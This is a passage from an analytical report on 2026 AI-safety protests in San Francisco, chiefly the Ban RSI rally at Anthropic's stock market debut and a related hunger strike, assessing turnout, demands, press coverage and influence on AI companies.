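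This demand would ultimately require less of the companies than the March one, but sooner. Under the March demand, a chief executive who promised a conditional pause could wait indefinitely for everyone else. The November page asked Anthropic to announce a plan to refrain from RSI and urge its rivals to follow, on the grounds that if everybody waits for somebody else to move, "all of humanity loses". That sounds like asking one company to go first, which Trazzi's group had carefully avoided. By December, Ban RSI had broadened the request to all the major labs and added that it was not asking for a unilateral pause.

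The LessWrong post *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (Raemon, 2026) gives one participant's reasons for going. Raemon thought that Amodei sincerely sees losing control of AI as a real but manageable risk, and that his real fear is people misusing AI or taking over with it. As Raemon understood it, Anthropic plans to race to build the most powerful AI it can safely control, then use that AI to improve the world's position. Raemon didn't rule this out completely, but thought the company was overestimating both how easy the technical problem is and its own ability to stop at the right moment. Founders tend to be too optimistic about their own plans, which usually does little harm because a start-up that misses its goal may still build something useful.

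Another participant thought the protesters had been too polite. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praised the turnout and energy but complained that some of the signs were inside jokes with the company. One read "What did METR see?", a reference to an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Another, addressed to Anthropic, read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". One speaker ended by shouting "shut it down!" to cheers, then grabbed the microphone again to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement (RSI). Tadepalli thought a reporter would see the protest as a family squabble.

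The correction was at least accurate, because Ban RSI was not asking Anthropic to shut down. But the complaint about the signs is fair. The March marchers had carried in-jokes too, and a joke that only AI researchers understand suggests that the people holding the signs expected to meet mostly AI researchers. Tadepalli had helped organise a strike by University of California graduate students in 2022. Many strikers liked their supervisors and worried about offending them, but the professors understood that the dispute was with the university. Tadepalli expected sympathetic Anthropic employees to be just as understanding.

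Four days after the rally, Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. According to Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, he demanded that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement, stop training and developing AI altogether, and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. These demands do not depend on what other companies do. On Thanksgiving several people joined him for what Davis called a "non-meal". On 2 December, the tenth day of the strike, Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, observed a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

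That gap is real but not necessarily hypocritical. After April, the groups had good reason to fear that anything drastic would remind people of the attack on Altman's home. Someone can also think that a danger is extreme and that breaking the law would make governments less likely to deal with it, which is roughly Elmore's position.

### Turnout, breadth and frequency

The table compares the four main San Francisco protests. Two were on Saturdays and two on Thursdays, when most people are at work.

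| Date (2026) | Day | Notice | Groups | Estimates of the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Saturday | Probably several weeks | Stop the AI Race and about six others | "Dozens" to nearly 200 |
| 11 July | Saturday | Not known | 13 groups | Just over 100 to about 400 |
| 17 September | Thursday | Two days | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 19 November | Thursday | A couple of days | Ban RSI, with Stop AI also present | Around 100 or slightly more |

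Turnout probably rose between March and July, but the estimates overlap so much that it could have stayed the same or fallen. By most estimates, both autumn protests were smaller than the July march. Their size is weak evidence about support for the cause, because people with jobs who would march on a Saturday may be unable to come on a Thursday morning with two days' notice.

The fairest comparison is between the two Thursday protests, which had about the same notice. The November one drew roughly four times as many people as the September one, despite wet weather. The occasion, rather than growth in the movement, could explain most of the increase. Anthropic was about to make many of its employees rich on the basis of a document that mentioned existential risk, which gave people who had been angry with the company for months an obvious day to protest. The September protest, on the last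 morning of a Salesforce conference, had no similar draw. Ban RSI may also have been better at getting people to come.

All of these crowds were far smaller than the millions Krueger had hoped for. Even 400 people would be only about a third more than the 300 who marched in London in February.

The movement broadened in July and then seems to have narrowed again. Thirteen groups were listed, but that works out at about 30 marchers per group on the highest estimate and fewer than ten on the lowest, so some may have sent only a handful. In November, KQED reported worries about an AI bubble as well as about losing control. Still, the rally had a single technical demand, its slogan used an abbreviation that few passers-by would know, and its jokes were for insiders. The campaign had only two days to find a crowd, so it probably reached mostly people who already followed the subject.

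No one had named a current or former lab employee among the March marchers, but in November a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, spoke outside his old office. He had publicly resigned in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

The clearest growth was in how often protests took place. Sixteen weeks passed between the March and July marches, then about ten weeks before the September rally and nine more before the November one. Callender's hunger strike began within days of the November rally, and Ban RSI has called another rally for Monday 7 December at the State Capitol in Sacramento, 18 days after its first. The San Francisco Focal reported that the November protest was at least the second outside Anthropic in a week. More people were willing to organise protests, and they no longer all belonged to one group. But more frequent protests do not show that the number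 of supporters grew, because the same few supporters could attend several of them.

The choice of Sacramento fits Trazzi's turn towards politics. California could regulate companies headquartered there, though a state legislature can't arrange a worldwide pause. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety non-profit Palisade Research, argued at the time of the November protest that governments should now forbid companies to develop technology that, by the companies' own account, endangers everyone.

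### Influence on the press and the companies

Ban RSI's November rally drew far more press attention than the march in March, which no major American newspaper seems to have covered. Ban RSI lists coverage of the rally by the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, the Guardian, CNBC and AFP. At least three of these items were part of live coverage of Anthropic's stock market debut. Editors had already assigned reporters to the company that day, and those reporters could cover the protest too. The date was well chosen, but a march on an ordinary Saturday might still get very little coverage.

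None of the chief executives whose offices the marchers visited in March is known to have made the promise they asked for. Dario Amodei came closest in September, when he publicly called for AI development to slow down. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly backed the call.

Supporting a slowdown is different from promising to stop, because a company can slow down and still train stronger models. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would let the government block risky training and might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would address companies' fear of stopping alone, since it would bind their American rivals too. But Amodei said he opposed a general pause.

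No source credits the protests with prompting the September calls. The rally at Dreamforce can't have prompted Amodei's, because SFist had already reported his change of position when it announced the rally. The July march came earlier and could in principle have contributed. The letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed later that month is a more likely influence, because a company can ignore a few hundred protesters much more easily than its own employees. Some of those employees may have seen or read about the protests, but nobody has shown that this is why they signed.

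The best hint that outside pressure reached Anthropic comes from a New York Times essay by Jasmine Sun, which Tadepalli quotes. Sun reported that some employees had begun asking whether the company should stop training better models now, even if its competitors continued. This goes further than anything the March marchers requested. Amodei rejected the idea and urged his staff to stop listening to outside activists. His comment suggests he thought some staff were listening, although he may have meant activists who write essays and talk to employees in private rather than the marchers.
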